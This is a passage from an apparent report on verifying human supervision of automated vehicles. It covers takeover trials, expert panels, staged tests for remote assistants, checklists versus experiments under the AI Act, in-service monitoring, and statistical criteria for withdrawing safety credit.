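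The result agrees with the earlier track test by Victor and colleagues, in which 28% of drivers hit the object. This result applies to beginners on an otherwise empty track, using one 2021 version of the software. An owner with a year's experience might react earlier or trust the car even more.

### What experts can replace

Trials with ordinary drivers are slow, and the number of events to test grows quickly when several assistance systems interact. Manufacturers would therefore like to use the Code's expert panel instead. *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, by Galaske, Farid and Bengler, tested whether experts judge failures more precisely than non-experts. In a BMW simulator, 19 employees who had worked on controllability and 33 people without that experience went through the same eight events, such as a sudden steering torque or an obstacle on the road. After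 each event, they rated how disturbing it was.

The experts' ratings were about as scattered as the non-experts', so a smaller panel of experts would be less reliable than a larger panel of non-experts. The experts' typical rating was more severe in all eight events, but the difference was statistically clear in only three. Both groups became used to repeated events to a similar extent.

A panel is therefore useful for rejecting bad designs early and for finding the hardest event to put in a trial, but it cannot show what share of ordinary drivers would succeed. The comparison group was not very representative of ordinary drivers either, since it came from around BMW's development centre, had an average age of 33 and was only 10% female.

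L3Pilot, a European project that tested Level 3 cars on public roads, produced a successor to the RESPONSE 3 code, titled *Code of Practice for the development of Automated Driving Functions*. Cao, Griffon and colleagues (2021) wrote it for a group that included BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz, Renault and Toyota. EUCAR's edition consists of yes-or-no questions for each phase, from a function's first definition to the years after its launch.

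The questions about controllability follow the order of development. Engineers first consider what drivers need and whether drivers can override the system intuitively. Experts then test a prototype that resembles the final design, and their tests include normal transitions as well as failures. Before launch, the manufacturer confirms that drivers notice the signals quickly enough, respond when they must, and can still control the car after it drops from full automation to a reduced mode. It also has to find out how secondary tasks, such as using a phone, affect takeover times, and forbid those that delay takeover too much.

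EUCAR accepts customer trials, expert assessments or both for the final approval. Given the results from BMW's simulator, a manufacturer that counts on a takeover in its safety case should not use expert assessments alone.

### Staging requests for remote assistants

Completing enough runs is easier with remote assistants, who can each answer dozens of staged requests in an hour. Each request replays a recorded scene with no vehicle attached, so a wrong answer harms nobody. The assistant described at the end of the previous section may wrongly approve a path in at most 1 of 1,000 requests. To show that they meet this limit, assistants would have to answer 2,995 requests without a wrong approval. At a minute each, that is about 50 hours of work, or 50 minutes for each of 60 assistants.

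Such a trial tests the service as a whole. If an assistant answers all of 50 requests correctly, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the assistant's success rate is at least 94%, so it needs a longer test to find individual assistants who make too many mistakes.

Most requests in real work propose a safe path, so they give the assistant no chance to approve a dangerous one. Suppose that 2% of real requests contain a path that the assistant should refuse (an invented figure). A limit of 1 wrong approval in 1,000 requests then means assistants may miss at most 5% of the dangerous paths. Showing this requires a test in which assistants refuse all of 59 dangerous paths.

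The tester could hide those 59 among 590 requests, which would cut the work by about four-fifths. But assistants who see a dangerous path in one of every ten requests will probably look harder than those who see one in 50, so a company that shortens the trial should repeat part of it at the natural rate. The school bus in Austin would make a good staged request, with the stop arms fully visible in some versions and partly hidden in others.

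### Checklists and experiments

All this takes time and money, so companies and regulators have a strong reason to prefer checklists. Langer and colleagues illustrate how an auditor might turn Article 14 of the AI Act into a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, has received adequate training and has a stop button. A checklist is quick, resembles the audits that companies already know, and gives a small firm without a compliance department something definite to do.

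A checklist can miss ineffective oversight, and auditors could keep adding items to it indefinitely, for example on the overseer's skills or the longest permitted shift. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it was the best one possible.

Three of the 20 Autopilot drivers hit the target, although an auditor with a checklist would have passed them all. The tester had asked them to read a manual that told them to pay attention and to intervene immediately at a system limit, and they were holding the wheel and looking at the road.

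Experiments also have weaknesses. They require people who know how to design and interpret studies of human behaviour, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. The results may not transfer to another setting. The track study, for example, tested a single software version at low speed. Langer and colleagues leave open how to balance the two methods, but suggest that an auditor could call for an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result.

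That suggestion is too lenient for a supervisor on whom a safety case depends, because a checklist would have given a clear but wrong result for the Autopilot drivers. If a company claims credit for a supervisor in its risk calculation, that supervisor needs a trial, however good the paperwork looks. A checklist is still enough for equipment and certificates.

Regulators already combine several methods to test the vehicle. The UK Government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* uses an audit of the safety documents, a physical check of the displays and a demonstration drive to test the rule that a lane keeping system must recognise when to hand back control. The text of Regulation No. 171 on EUR-Lex has annexes on audits, physical tests and judging whether a simulation is credible. TNO says design guidelines can be used for evaluation once measuring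 tools and criteria are added. A combined scheme for supervisors also needs a trial with people. The table applies such a scheme to the two specimens from the previous section.

| Step | Level 3 motorway driver | Remote assistant | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The manual explains the limits; the request includes sound and vibration | Licence, training record and breaks are in order; refusals carry no penalty | Correct the gap |
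| Physical test | The car keeps its lane for 16 seconds without markings, then stops by itself | The workstation blocks approval when the picture is too old | Repair the equipment before testing people |
| Expert review | Experts try the takeovers and choose the hardest | Experienced assistants choose the hardest scenes | Redesign |
| Trial with people | 299 clean runs for 99%, or 29 for 90% | 2,995 staged requests without a wrong approval, and a separate count of late answers | Give no credit |
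| Checks in service | Unanswered requests and near misses | Errors, waiting times and drills | Suspend the credit |

The steps run from cheap to expensive, so the company does not waste a trial on a car whose warning sound is too quiet.

### Checks in service

Even a well-designed trial misses some failures. Among 29 well-rested volunteers who know they are being observed, nobody may fall asleep or become ill. The RESPONSE 3 code doesn't cover anything after the start of production. EUCAR fills part of this gap by asking manufacturers to look for misuse, loss of driving skill and other long-term effects, and to collect anonymous data on misuse from the cars. It also calls for recorded data to show whether the driver or the system was in control before and during an incident.

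**Unanswered takeover requests.** A fleet produces far more data than any trial. If the safety case assumes that drivers leave 0.5% of requests unanswered, a fleet with 10,000 requests a month should have about 50 unanswered. A month with 80 is well outside the normal variation of about seven either way, and the manufacturer should find out why.

A confused driver who takes the wheel at once counts as a success in those figures. The manufacturer should therefore also record near misses (lane departures, emergency braking and times to collision below one second) in the 30 seconds after each takeover. It should record the total number of takeovers as well, because 20 near misses in 1,000 takeovers are much worse than 20 in 100,000.

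Most wrong approvals by assistants end without harm, so complaints and crashes reveal only a few of them. A second assistant should review a random sample of recordings without seeing the first one's answer. If assistants make one error in 1,000 requests, a sample of 500 will usually contain none, so the company should review a larger share of the risky requests, such as those to pass a bus.

**Waiting times.** The company needs a limit on the longest waits in addition to the two limits in the remote assistant's specimen. Suppose that assistants answer 950 of 1,000 requests in five seconds and the other 50 vehicles wait five minutes. The average is about 20 seconds and 95% of the answers arrive within a minute, so the service would meet both limits even though 50 vehicles had each blocked a lane for five minutes.

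Surprise drills test assistants with staged requests during normal shifts. Assistants should know that the drills will happen, but not when. Good times include the last hour of a night shift and the minutes after a shift change. The test of a citywide surge in calls can be one of these drills. A manufacturer cannot stage failures for its customers on public roads, but it can measure how quickly drivers respond to the genuine takeover request at every motorway exit. Because these requests are easy, the response times can reveal a worsening trend but cannot prove that drivers would cope with a hard request.

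**Retesting.** Tough describes how Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, reassessed a car after an over-the-air update and gave it a better grade. But an update that improves the car can make its supervisor worse. If the car makes half as many errors as before, drivers get less practice and may trust it more. The company should therefore retest supervisors when they have to act much less often, as well as when their screens or tasks change. It should also retest after staffing changes, such as a new contractor, longer shifts or a move to another city.

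A trial of 29 people after each update would catch a large drop in the success rate. If an update lowered the rate from 99% to 85%, at least one person would almost certainly fail. If it lowered the rate to 97%, all 29 would still succeed in about 41% of trials, so the company would have to use its service data to detect small declines.

### When to withdraw credit

Some signs should end the credit at once, because the evidence no longer describes the people or the system in use:

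- The company has changed the warning signals, the screen or the shift pattern without a new trial.
- A defect in driver monitoring or in the alarm means that the supervisor may not receive the request.
- The vehicles now drive faster, or in conditions harder than those in the trial.
- The company left failures out of the trial results without a valid reason.

A rising failure rate is harder to judge, since a few failures may be due to chance. Suppose a safety case requires 99% success and supervisors fail 11 times in 500 demands. If their true success rate were 99%, they would fail five times on average, and 11 or more times only a little over 1% of the time. The company should withdraw the credit on that evidence.

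The company could also act earlier, as soon as it can no longer show from its data that supervisors meet the requirement. For example, a trial with 29 successes and no failures supports a success rate of at least 90%. If one of the next ten supervisors fails in a comparable event, the lower bound drops to 88%, based on one failure in 39. The true rate may still be above 90%, but the company can no longer show that it is. Seven more successes would restore the bound to 90%. If the company recalculates after every event, the bound will sometimes fall below 90% by chance, so the company should set review dates in advance.

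Withdrawing the credit earlier is fairer, because the company received it for evidence of success and should lose it when that evidence no longer suffices. The vehicle then has to be safe enough without the supervisor's intervention. A robotaxi may have to avoid the junctions where it needs approval, and a Level 3 car may need a lower top speed. A Level 2 car has no substitute for an attentive driver, so the manufacturer has to switch the function off in the affected conditions until a new trial succeeds.
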